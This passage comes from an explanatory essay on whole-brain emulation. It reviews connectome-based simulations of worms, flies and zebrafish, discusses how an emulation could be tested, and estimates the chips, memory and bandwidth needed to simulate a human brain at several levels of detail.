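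So the 40-year delay in simulating the worm is weak evidence against copying, because for most of that time modellers had only a wiring diagram, which is just part of component knowledge. The delay does count against the expectation that the rest would follow quickly once the diagram existed.

Researchers have also tried the training approach on worms. Simeon and colleagues trained general networks on recordings from 284 worms and tested them on the second half of each recording. The networks predicted activity reasonably well for about 20 time steps (15 seconds). Doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. From this trend, the researchers estimated that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would take some 8,400 worms, though a model trained on that much data would still have no senses or body.

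Koene has warned that the worm's neurons are unusual, so a failure to emulate the worm may not carry over to mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues point to the worm's heavy reliance on signals that bypass the synapses, such as peptides, as well as the scarcity of spikes. A method that failed on the worm because it ignored peptides might do better in a brain that depends on them less. For the same reason, a successful worm emulation would be weak evidence about emulating people.

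### A fly brain run from its wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult fly. Every neuron is a point neuron that follows the same rule:

T × dv/dt = g − (v − V<sub>rest</sub>)

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V<sub>rest</sub> is its resting level of −52 millivolts, and T is 20 milliseconds. Whenever a connected neuron fires, the input g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, then fades within a few milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

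Shiu and colleagues determined the sign of each connection with software that predicts a synapse's transmitter from its appearance in the electron microscope images. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if the software predicted that more than half of its output synapses released GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. They took nearly all the other numbers from earlier work on flies, but chose the 0.275 millivolts so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would make the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

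The model contains no description of feeding, but when the researchers activated the sugar neurons on one side of the head, the MN9 on the other side responded more strongly, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis towards food. They then shuffled the connection strengths at random. Activating the sugar neurons had triggered MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but it did so in only one of 100 shuffled versions. This is good evidence that the result came from the wiring and not from a general property of large networks.

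The team compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were right. Most came from a single screen, in which the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched whether the proboscis lifted:

| Prediction | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| It will lift | 10 | 1 |
| It will not lift | 4 | 91 |

The model got 101 of the 106 right (95%), but always guessing "no" would have scored 87%, because most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis. A fairer summary is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that lift the proboscis, with one false positive. Shiu and colleagues also left out the screen, which lowered the overall accuracy to 84%. They mostly tested whether a neuron becomes active or matters for a movement, and they warn that the model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be correct.

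Some of the successful predictions were new. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e might attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to cancel a strong taste of sugar. Experiments confirmed both points. Activating the neurons stopped many flies from extending the proboscis to weak sugar water, but not to a solution 20 times stronger. The model also predicted that one group of touch neurons in the antenna would barely excite a neuron that triggers grooming, even though the group has 78 synapses onto it. Imaging confirmed this. Researchers could not have inferred it from the synapse count, because another group, with 103 synapses onto the same neuron, excites it strongly.

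The model's mistakes had recognisable causes. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it doesn't produce this response in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron that inhibits part of the feeding circuit, so activating Phantom may release the circuit from inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Another cell type, Usnea, matters a great deal to feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they blocked a gene in only the Usnea cells that is needed to make these peptides, the flies fed as poorly as if the cells had been silenced.

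### What the experimenters already knew

Shiu and colleagues needed to know the feeding circuit's inputs and outputs, but they did not need a theory of how it turns one into the other. Earlier research had identified the neurons that detect sugar, water and bitter substances, and had established what MN9 does. The team chose feeding and antennal grooming because experimenters had already worked out the inputs and outputs of both, and because the feeding circuit lies entirely within the scanned volume.

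That research also provided many of the findings used to check the model. It had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make the proboscis extend. The model correctly activated all ten in response to sugar, and eight of them activated MN9. In the grooming circuit, the model identified members of each cell type that earlier experiments had found important. These are real successes, but someone modelling an unstudied region would have no such findings to check against and would not know which neurons to activate or watch.

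Knowledge of fly physiology also mattered. Glutamate can excite or inhibit a fly's neurons, and the researchers assumed that it inhibits, as earlier experiments suggested. When they assumed instead that it excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. Accuracy stayed at 85% or above when they made every synapse 30% stronger or weaker and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, so getting the overall strength right apparently mattered less here than knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit.

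All of this is knowledge either of components or of how a circuit connects to the rest of the animal, and it falls well short of what Byrnes asks for. But for the human cortex, even knowledge of how circuits connect to the rest of the body is scarce. For example, nobody can identify the neuron whose firing means that a person has made a plan.

### What a body added to the fly

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work behind the announcement of a complete fly emulation. In the company's video, a simulated fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The team, which includes Shiu, connected his brain model to a published simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory signals to the brain model and the activity of a few output neurons back to the body.

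Those output neurons don't move the legs. They adjust controllers, separate programs that other researchers had trained to imitate the movements of real flies. The connectome and the additions therefore did different jobs:

| Behaviour | What the connectome model produced | What the team added |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | A response in MN9 when the fly touches sugar | Rules linking touch to taste neurons, and MN9 to the proboscis |
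| Cleaning the antennae | A response to simulated dust in neurons that trigger grooming | The movements themselves |
| Walking and turning | Activity in a few neurons linked to speed and steering | The leg movements, and how far each neuron changes speed or direction |
| Seeing | Activity in visual neurons, fed in from the task-trained model of fly vision | Very little, since vision barely affects what the fly does |
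| Escaping | Activity in escape neurons when the team stimulates neurons that detect approaching objects | Nothing yet, because the body can't perform an escape |

The team chose many of the links between neurons and movements by hand. Eon Systems compares these links to the steering wheel and pedals of a car, from which an observer can predict roughly where the car will go without knowing how the engine works. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from its brain, and the model uses only a handful. The company calls the model's visual input "somewhat 'decorative'". It also says nobody should take the work as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does.

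The publicity was less careful. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* describes behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". It also gives the accuracy of Shiu's model as 95%, but that figure is for the proboscis screen, and the overall figure was 91%.

Kenneth Hayworth, who studies flies and has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, publicly called the video misleading. He argued that researchers still don't know the precise electrical and molecular behaviour of each type of neuron and synapse, and that learning it will take years and possibly decades. He would accept a simulation as an uploaded fly if all of its 100,000 or more neurons behaved as they do in a real fly performing the same actions. His objection is somewhat more credible because he wants uploading to succeed.

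Lifelike movement is a poor sign that a brain model is working. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 model in which Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an ordinary artificial network to control a detailed fly body. The simulated fly followed the walking and flight paths of real flies, including rapid turns, even though the network didn't use a connectome. A better test of Eon's fly would be to shuffle its wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did with a brain model without a body, and see how much of the behaviour remains. If the fly still walked to its food, the controllers and hand-made links would be producing that behaviour, rather than the specific wiring. Eon's account doesn't include this comparison.

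The controllers also replace a large part of the animal's nervous system. The ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, has about 33,000 neurons, a fifth of a male's total. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes a wiring map that includes the cord. The neurons in the map fall into clusters, many of which contain cells that control a particular behaviour such as walking, feeding or grooming. A modeller could now try to simulate the cord from its wiring, which would be a much harder and more interesting demonstration.

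### Two approaches to the zebrafish

Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and transparent bodies, so researchers can record most of the brain at once. Because the fish's connectome isn't finished yet, they have built a different kind of model.

One simulation is close to the reverse-engineering approach. Fish keep their place in a stream by swimming against the way the scene around them appears to move. In 2016, researchers identified the types of neuron involved and worked out how they influence one another. Liu and colleagues turned that account into simZFish, in which a single unit stands for a whole population of similar neurons, and gave it a simulated body with two cameras for eyes. They later put the same controller in a robot, which held its position in moving water using vision alone. The model performs only this task, but it does so without a record of every neuron.

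Vishwanathan and colleagues instead mapped the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one fish, in a region of the brainstem that helps hold the eyes still. They used this map to run a very simple model in which each neuron's activity depends on the weighted sum of its inputs. The model predicted how strongly each group of neurons responds to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. As with the fly's feeding circuit, the researchers already knew what the circuit does and used earlier findings about its cells.

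### Testing a copy that nobody understands

A copyist may not be able to explain the finished model, so there has to be a way to test it without an explanation. The simplest way is to hold back some recordings of the real brain, run the model under the same conditions, and compare its activity with those recordings. Researchers have done this with a larval zebrafish, recording more than 70,000 of its neurons for two hours while it watched nine kinds of moving pattern or changing light. Immer and colleagues trained a network on the recordings from eight of the nine and tested it on the last. The network predicted the next moment better than later ones, and training it first on two other fish didn't help.

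A high score on such a test can be misleading because calcium signals change slowly, so predicting that the next second will look like this one will often be nearly right. Testers should compare the model's score with the score from that simple prediction, just as they should compare the result of the proboscis screen with the score from always answering "no".

Stimulating or silencing neurons is a stricter test, because it can expose a model that has the right activity for the wrong reasons, like the two-neuron model with the wrong recovery rate. Shiu and colleagues silenced six cell types that their model required for drinking, and silencing five of them reduced flies' response to water. They also silenced five that the model did not require, and one of those, Usnea, mattered in the fly. Silencing is a weaker test if the model was trained on the same kind of result. Cowley and colleagues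 trained a model on how male flies court when each of 23 types of visual neuron is silenced, so they tested it against recordings of neural activity instead and found a correlation of 35%.

The next test is whether the model behaves like the animal in situations that weren't used to build it. A fly emulation could be given a new layout of food and obstacles, or the same food when hungry and when full. Hunger changes how a real fly responds to sugar, but Shiu's model doesn't represent hunger. An emulation would pass if its behaviour fell within the range seen in real flies.

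Learning takes longest to test, and no existing model of a whole worm or fly has passed a test of it. Worms become more attracted to smells they have met together with food, and flies remember being rejected by a mate. A model with fixed connections can't reproduce either kind of learning. Flies can also be used to test whether a model copies one particular animal. Even genetically identical flies differ in habits that persist for days, such as a preference for turning left or right. If a model based on a scan of one fly could predict which way that fly tended to turn, it would have emulated a small part of that individual.

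In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Charl Linssen and Randal Koene propose two kinds of tests for a human emulation. The first kind compares the emulation's neural activity with the original's, including how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, which cells fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. The second kind uses standard tests of a person's abilities, such as finding a way through a maze or remembering which letter appeared several steps back in a sequence, along with questions about the person's own memories. The goal is to match the original person rather than to score well, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic.

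They would use the results to decide how much detail is worth including, much as researchers could by removing details from a worm model one at a time. Tests can also catch purely numerical faults. If a simulation's time steps are too long, its neurons start to fire in unison for no biological reason, and the synchrony disappears when the steps are shortened.

This is the best reply copyists have to the complaint that they wouldn't recognise a good copy, but it is incomplete. Linssen and Koene accept that there is no agreed set of tests for activity or behaviour, that nobody knows which tests are indispensable or what score would be good enough, and that passing all of them would be necessary but not sufficient. They also expect the change of body to alter a person's needs and goals, so they suggest testing soon after the upload to keep this from confusing the results. The tests also don't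 answer Byrnes's objection about debugging.

Even simulations of small animals lack standard tests. Zanichelli and colleagues name this as one of the field's three general problems and ask for tests that cover behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances as well as predicted activity. Each team mostly chooses its own measure. The BAAIWorm team reports an error in correlations, Shiu's team reports the share of predictions that were correct, and Eon offers a video, so nobody can say which simulation is closest to being an emulation.

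### What would decide between the two views

The fly results support copying more strongly than the worm results count against it. A crude model of the fly with one adjustable number predicted things about feeding that its builders didn't know, which would be hard to explain if wiring were useless without a theory of what it is for. The model's failures also fit the copying view fairly well. Shiu and colleagues concluded that they likely occurred because the model left out baseline activity and a class of chemical, which are both facts about components.

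Byrnes could reasonably reply that feeding was the easy part. It involves only a few steps from tongue to muscle, and researchers had spent years on it. They could tell that the model was wrong about Usnea because they had already studied Usnea. A simulation of a whole fly that learned and had moods would contain thousands of such errors, interacting in circuits whose correct behavior nobody knew. The fish robot also shows how much a team can do with a small model when it knows what a circuit is for.

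Researchers could settle more of this question with the worm than with any other animal, because they might realistically measure all of its parts. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's nervous system to measure the input-output function of every neuron. If they succeed, and add the peptides, the gap junctions and the rules by which synapses change, modellers would then assemble these measurements into a model without fitting anything to the worm's behaviour or adding trained controllers. They would finalise the model before testing it. In the decisive test, which no worm model has passed, the simulated worm would meet a new smell together with food. It should afterwards seek out that smell, as real worms do, and lose the preference when researchers silence the neurons that real worms need for it.

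If the model passed, the copying view would be right about at least one whole animal. If it failed, the conclusion would depend on how somebody repaired it, since a copyist can always say that a measurement was missing. Two teams could start from the same broken model. One would have only the test results and the means to measure more components, while the other could also use everything biologists know about what the worm's circuits do. If the first team got the model working about as soon as the second, functional understanding would be helpful but not necessary. If only the second team succeeded, Byrnes would be right that a copyist without that understanding gets stuck, even with an animal that has just 302 neurons.

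Koene's warning would still apply to the answer, so someone would need to repeat the contest with the fly. Researchers have now mapped the fly's nerve cord as well as its brain, and a copy of the fly would have to walk using that cord, without borrowed controllers. It would also have to remember being rejected by a mate.

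## Why present computers cannot yet run a faithful human brain simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern graphics chip can run a model of a worm's or a fly's whole brain. A human brain has nearly 700,000 times as many neurons as Shiu and colleagues' fly model, and the largest simulations of it run many times slower than real time. But raw calculating speed is no longer the main obstacle to a faithful simulation. For models of moderate detail, the biggest AI clusters already have roughly enough speed and more than enough memory. Whether they can move data fast enough depends on how programmers write the simulation, and nobody has the measurements needed to make it faithful.

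### Arithmetic, memory and communication

A brain simulation applies its update rules in small time steps, typically a tenth of a millisecond long. To keep pace with a living brain, the computer has to complete 10,000 steps every second, which places three demands on it.

Arithmetic is the easiest computing requirement to count, usually in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating the simplest spiking neuron takes between 4 and 40 operations per simulated millisecond, while a neuron with realistic ion channels takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Dividing the neuron into compartments multiplies the number of operations. A synapse is simpler than a neuron, but a human brain has about 2,000 synapses for every neuron, so synapses usually account for most of the operations.

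The computer also needs memory for the state of every synapse. Storing four four-byte numbers for each of 170 trillion synapses would take 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes). This memory has to be fast, because the processor must read the numbers before it can update them and write them back afterwards. The rate at which it can read and write them, called memory bandwidth, often limits the simulation's speed before the processor's arithmetic speed does.

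Communication becomes a problem because no single chip can hold the model. When a neuron on one chip fires, the chips that hold its targets must receive the spike before they can calculate their later steps. If each neuron fires once per second on average, 8.6 million of the brain's neurons fire in each step, and in real time the chips have only a ten-thousandth of a second to finish the step and exchange the spikes. Programmers can reduce the traffic by putting closely connected neurons on the same chip, or by combining all the spikes bound for one processor into a single message. Even so, adding processors eventually yields smaller gains in speed. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 simulation whose speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but lost 23% to overhead at 8,192.

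Processing speed has grown much faster than memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth between chips, a widening gap that computer engineers call the memory wall. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, these rates compound to factors of about 59,000, 110 and 29. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can do 42,400 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

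### What each level of detail costs

The table below converts estimates for a human brain into numbers of H100s, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies use. An H100 can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations per second, hold 80 gigabytes in memory and read about 3 terabytes per second from it. The last column counts only the chips needed for the arithmetic if every chip ran at its peak.

| What the computer runs | Operations per second | Memory | H100 chips for the arithmetic |
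|---|---|---|---|
| Software that matches the brain's tasks | 10<sup>15</sup> | No estimate | 15 |
| Level 3, populations of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 terabytes | 15 |
| Level 4, spiking network | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8 petabytes | 15,000 |
| Neurons with five compartments | About 10<sup>19</sup> | 1–3 petabytes | 150,000 |
| Level 5, electrophysiology | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 petabytes | 150 million |
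| Level 6, metabolome | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,000 petabytes | 150 billion |
| Level 7, proteome | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10,000 petabytes | 1.5 trillion |
| Levels 8–9, protein complexes | 10<sup>27</sup>–10<sup>30</sup> | 100,000–1,000,000 petabytes | 15 trillion or more |
| Level 10, single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 310 billion petabytes | More than 10<sup>29</sup> |

The numbered levels come from the roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, who call their figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". The row for five compartments comes from the final edition of the 2025 report, in which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation would need about 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. The first row comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would be enough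 to do what the brain does, given the right software.

Level 5 seems to need a thousand times more computation than the row above it, although both represent voltages and ion channels. This is mainly because the roadmap assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of five. The roadmap's figure also looks about ten times too high. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, but then multiply by 10,000 steps per second. Multiplying by the 1,000 milliseconds in a second gives 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second.

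The memory estimates contain a larger error. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's storage range as 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 1.12 × 10<sup>28</sup> bits. The upper figure comes from a model with 10<sup>15</sup> compartments, each described by 14 bytes. That makes 1.12 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits, or 14 petabytes, so the published figure is about a hundred billion times too large.

No foreseeable computer could run the simulations at the bottom of the table. Programs that follow every atom usually simulate picoseconds to nanoseconds, and only a few microseconds even on the best hardware, whereas an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such programs to help indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models.

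Simulating a body and its surroundings would add very little to any of these totals. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the body's roughly 600 muscles would take about a hundred trillion operations per second, and that convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred trillion. Running both would take perhaps ten H100s.

### Paying for ignorance with computing power

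The difference between 15 chips and 150,000 or 150 million shows how much computation functional understanding could save. Someone who knows what a circuit does can often replace it with something far simpler. For example, a nursing rat has 9,000 oxytocin neurons. If each were modeled with five compartments and needed 3.5 million operations per second, simulating them would take over nine trillion operations between one pulse of oxytocin and the next. Byrnes's one-line rule for the same pulses would take almost no computation, though it would miss some of what the cells do.

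Someone who doesn't know which details of the brain matter has to simulate them all. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimates that going from a spiking network to a model with thousands of compartments per neuron multiplies the arithmetic by 10,000, and that adding the cell's chemistry multiplies it by another 1,000. They suggest that computing power can substitute for understanding, but the amount needed grows so quickly that this is practical only for the first step or two of added detail.

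The saving doesn't always require a theory of what the brain is doing, because a better description of a component can also save a great deal. The network with which Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a cortical neuron had 9.2 million parameters, while the smallest design by Spieler and colleagues, which grouped neighbouring synapses, had about 8,000. Suppose that every human neuron needed such an imitation, and that each parameter cost one multiplication and one addition per millisecond:

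2 × 9,200,000 × 1,000 × 86 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second

2 × 8,000 × 1,000 × 86 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second

The second design would run on about 20,000 H100s, while the first would need more than 20 million. Both totals overestimate what simulating a real brain would take, since most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that are probably easier to imitate. The thousandfold reduction came from knowing something about how dendrites combine their inputs, not from knowing what the cell contributes to thought.

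Scaling the roadmap's level 5 estimate by the number of neurons suggests that a very detailed simulation of a fly brain would need only about 190 H100s. Copyists could use such a simulation to find out which details are unnecessary before they model larger animals. This would weaken the link between understanding a brain and the computing needed to simulate it, as long as what is unnecessary in a fly is also unnecessary in a person.

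Carlsmith's estimate is a poor guide to how much computing a brain emulation would need. It is for a machine that performs the same tasks as a brain by any method, and such a machine doesn't have to contain anyone's memories or anything like neurons. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he also sets aside the difficulty of creating the software and says that the computer would have to meet further requirements for memory and bandwidth. Engineers who can't write such software can train it, but training takes far more computing than running the result. The heavy computing then comes before the program exists, as it would for someone copying a brain who ran a detailed model to derive a simple one.

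### Adding up five-compartment neurons

The five-compartment model is a useful test case because it is near the limit of what present machines can do. Zanichelli and colleagues chose it to illustrate moderate complexity. Its neurons have ion channels, and its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which each spike uses up part of a synapse's pool of resources, which then recovers. A rough reconstruction shows why the model needs about 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

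With about 700 operations per compartment per millisecond, one neuron needs 3.5 million operations per second. For all the neurons, that comes to

3.5 million × 86 billion ≈ 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

Updating a synapse takes about eight operations, 10,000 times a second:

8 × 10,000 × 170 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second

Synapses make up about 98% of the total, so using simpler neurons would barely reduce it unless the synapses became simpler too. The report by Zanichelli and colleagues gives 5 to 10 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a mouse. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, which implies 0.6 to 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, consistent with the total here.

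Dividing by the speed of one H100 gives the number of chips that could do this arithmetic in real time:

1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> ÷ 67 trillion ≈ 210,000 chips

Memory requires fewer chips. The report's 1 to 3 petabytes would fit on 12,500 to 37,500. Those figures leave out long-term learning, which needs extra variables at each synapse to record its recent activity. Allowing 3 to 5 petabytes to include them raises the number to between 37,500 and 62,500 chips.

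Judged only by arithmetic speed and memory, one large AI cluster could run the model. xAI's Colossus had 100,000 H100s when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their first version, and xAI had expanded it to about 200,000 chips by 2025. At 67 trillion operations per second each, 200,000 H100s would provide 1.34 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, almost exactly what the model needs. They would also have 16 petabytes of memory, at least three times what it needs. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes could also hold the model, and at peak speed it could do the arithmetic about eight times slower than real time.

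Larger figures for these clusters overstate the speed available for simulating a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues credit the original Colossus with over 100 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, apparently enough for seven human brains. But that speed depends on circuits that multiply large, full tables of numbers, as most AI models require. The table of a brain's connections is nearly empty, since each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, and the table's entries change from moment to moment. A brain simulation therefore has to run mostly on the chip's slower general-purpose circuits.

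Reading the memory is a much bigger problem. If the program updates every synapse at every step, it has to read all 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second. At 3 terabytes per second for each chip, that takes

2.7 petabytes × 10,000 ÷ 3 terabytes ≈ 9 million chips

A cluster of 200,000 H100s would therefore run the model at least 45 times slower than real time, with most of its arithmetic circuits idle. Actual programs also fall well short of the hardware's theoretical speed. The 2006 simulation that Sandberg and Bostrom describe used a computer with a nominal 1,045 operations per second for each synapse, and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. That is a nominal 6.2 million operations per synapse per simulated second, compared with the 80,000 calculated above. Differences between the models explain part of the gap, but a count of the essential operations is clearly a minimum.

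### Updating a synapse only when something happens

Most of those updates are wasted. A synapse whose neuron fires once a second receives one spike in 10,000 steps, and for the other 9,999 it merely recovers along a predictable curve. If x<sub>0</sub> is the fraction of its resources left after a spike and T is its recovery time, the fraction available after a further time t is

x(t) = 1 − (1 − x<sub>0</sub>) × e<sup>−t/T</sup>

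A synapse left with 60% of its resources, and with a recovery time of half a second, will have about 95% after a second. In event-driven simulation, the program calculates this once, when the next spike arrives, instead of updating the synapse in 10,000 steps. Even if that calculation takes 100 operations, rather than the eight needed for each step, synapses that receive one spike a second need only 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second altogether, 800 times fewer than before. The neurons still need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, because their voltages change continuously, and they now account for about 95% of the arithmetic.

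| Demand | H100 chips if every synapse updates at each step | H100 chips if synapses update only on a spike |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 210,000 | 5,000 |
| Reading the synapses from memory | 9 million | 4,000 |
| Holding the model in memory | 37,500–62,500 | 37,500–62,500 |

(The last column assumes one spike per second for each neuron, and 64 bytes read and written for each event.)

Event-driven simulation makes memory capacity the main limit, because idle synapses still have to be stored. Estimates of only 10,000 to 40,000 chips for a human emulation are compatible with the 210,000 above because they assume event-driven updating, so arithmetic no longer matters much. They also assume that the model takes less memory, either because its numbers are stored with less precision or because its weakest synapses are deleted. A model of 1 petabyte would fit on 12,500 chips, and one of 3.2 petabytes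 on 40,000. The lower end of the range is optimistic, because nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing half its synapses.

The full saving will not appear in practice, because chips read scattered pieces of memory much less efficiently than long continuous stretches, and the spikes still have to travel between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues add that in large, dense networks with high firing rates, keeping track of events can cancel out the benefit. They also note that few simulators for graphics chips support event-driven updates, and that neuroscientists have only recently begun to use such chips on a large scale. More compartments per neuron would also reduce the benefit. With 500 instead of five, the neurons alone would need 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, or about 450,000 H100s, however rarely they fired.

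Neuromorphic chips build the event-driven method into the hardware. They imitate neurons and synapses, typically keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and work mainly when spikes arrive. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point, a much larger system at Sandia National Laboratories, has over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain, but matching the brain's synapses would take more than 1,300, because Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron. These machines suit simple neuron models best. Models with detailed ion channels are hard to run on them, for the same reason that such models gain little from event-driven software.

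### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have been running networks of impressive size for two decades.

| Year | What the model represented | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A network the size of a human brain | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | Spiking | 50 days |
| 2006 | A sheet of cortex | 22 million | 11 billion | Six compartments with ion channels | 99 minutes |
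| 2007 | A network with learning synapses | 8 million | 50 billion | Simple spiking | 10 seconds |
| 2024 | A human brain | 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 per neuron | Point | 65 to 119 seconds |
| 2025 | A mouse's cortex | About 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments with ion channels | About half a minute |

The oldest entry has the most neurons. Eugene Izhikevich ran it on a cluster of only 27 processors. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that this was possible because the program generated the connections each time it needed them instead of storing them. This method works when the wiring follows a formula, but it can't work for a copied brain, because the computer has to store that brain's particular connections. Izhikevich's simulation therefore avoided the storage demand that makes emulation hard.

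The 2024 simulation is a more serious attempt. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Lu and colleagues built it for 14,012 graphics chips. Lu's team divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide and used brain scans of living people to estimate how many neurons each cube contains and how likely any two cubes are to be connected. Every neuron is a point neuron with four types of receptor. Cortical neurons have an average of 1,000 incoming synapses, and those in the cerebellum and brainstem have 100.

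These simplifications allowed the model to fit in the cluster's memory. With 16 gigabytes per chip, the cluster had about 224 terabytes, less than a tenth of the 2.7 petabytes that moderately detailed synapses would need. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired. At those speeds, simulating the experiment in which rats link a taste with an illness eight hours later would take 22 to 40 days.

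Lu and colleagues tuned the model until its activity resembled brain scans of a person who was rating pictures. Its predicted blood-flow signals correlated with the real ones at 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input. Its predictions of the person's emotional ratings correlated with the actual ratings at 0.655. This is an achievement for such a large model, but it is weak evidence about the neurons inside. A cube contains about two million neurons on average, and the scan supplies one signal for all of them. An enormous number of different circuits could produce that signal, just as hundreds of thousands of versions of the lobster's stomach circuit produced the same rhythm.

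The mouse cortex that a Japanese and American team simulated on the supercomputer Fugaku has roughly a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the human brain model by Lu and colleagues, but each neuron is much more realistic. Shiu's fly model is smaller still and its neurons are extremely simple, yet it predicted the effects of switching on particular cells, because its wiring came from a real fly. The human model can't do this, because none of its neurons corresponds to a particular cell in anyone's head. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that supercomputers can now simulate "simplified mammalian scale brains". The simplification matters as much as the scale, because the number of neurons shows how much a computer can hold, and a model with random wiring can have as many neurons as a copy of a real brain.

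### What stops a cluster of 200,000 chips

A cluster of 200,000 H100s would have just about enough arithmetic capacity to simulate a human brain with five-compartment neurons, even without event-driven software, and it would have ample memory. Reading that memory would slow an ordinary program to a small fraction of real time, but a well-written event-driven program might avoid this. Communication is the least certain part, since nobody has tried to exchange spikes among that many chips for a model of this kind. It would probably limit the speed, but a simulation that took a minute to produce each second of brain activity could still show whether the model recognised a face.

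The team would then have to load the strengths of 170 trillion synapses into memory, and even the number of synapses is uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers have a "surprisingly poor understanding" of how many synapses human neurons have in different parts of the brain, and the roadmap assumed about six times as many. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Recordings could not supply the missing values either, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a living human brain. With invented values, the machine would run at full speed and produce some kind of activity, but it would not reproduce any actual person's brain.

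In the summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips as the primary bottlenecks for simulating mammals. In a separate three-page overview of everything published with the report, they say the main barrier is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. These statements are compatible because the first is about which parts of a computer limit the simulation, and the second is about what keeps the models from improving. In 2008, by contrast, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold back a successful programme. The fastest supercomputer then could do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and El Capitan can do more than a thousand times as many.

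Limits on computing may still delay the making of the model. Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill more than a zettabyte, or a million petabytes, which is several hundred thousand times as much as the running model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues think that compression could reduce this by a factor of 128 without spoiling the tracing of neurons, and that existing networks could carry the data if it were processed next to the microscopes. They don't estimate how much computing it would take to fit the model's unknown values, because that varies so much with the method, but it could easily be more than the finished model needs to run. A thousand trial runs of one simulated minute each, at a hundredth of real speed, would occupy the whole cluster for 69 days. Lu and colleagues reduced the computing needed by first tuning a version with 0.2 billion neurons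 and using the results to set up the full one.

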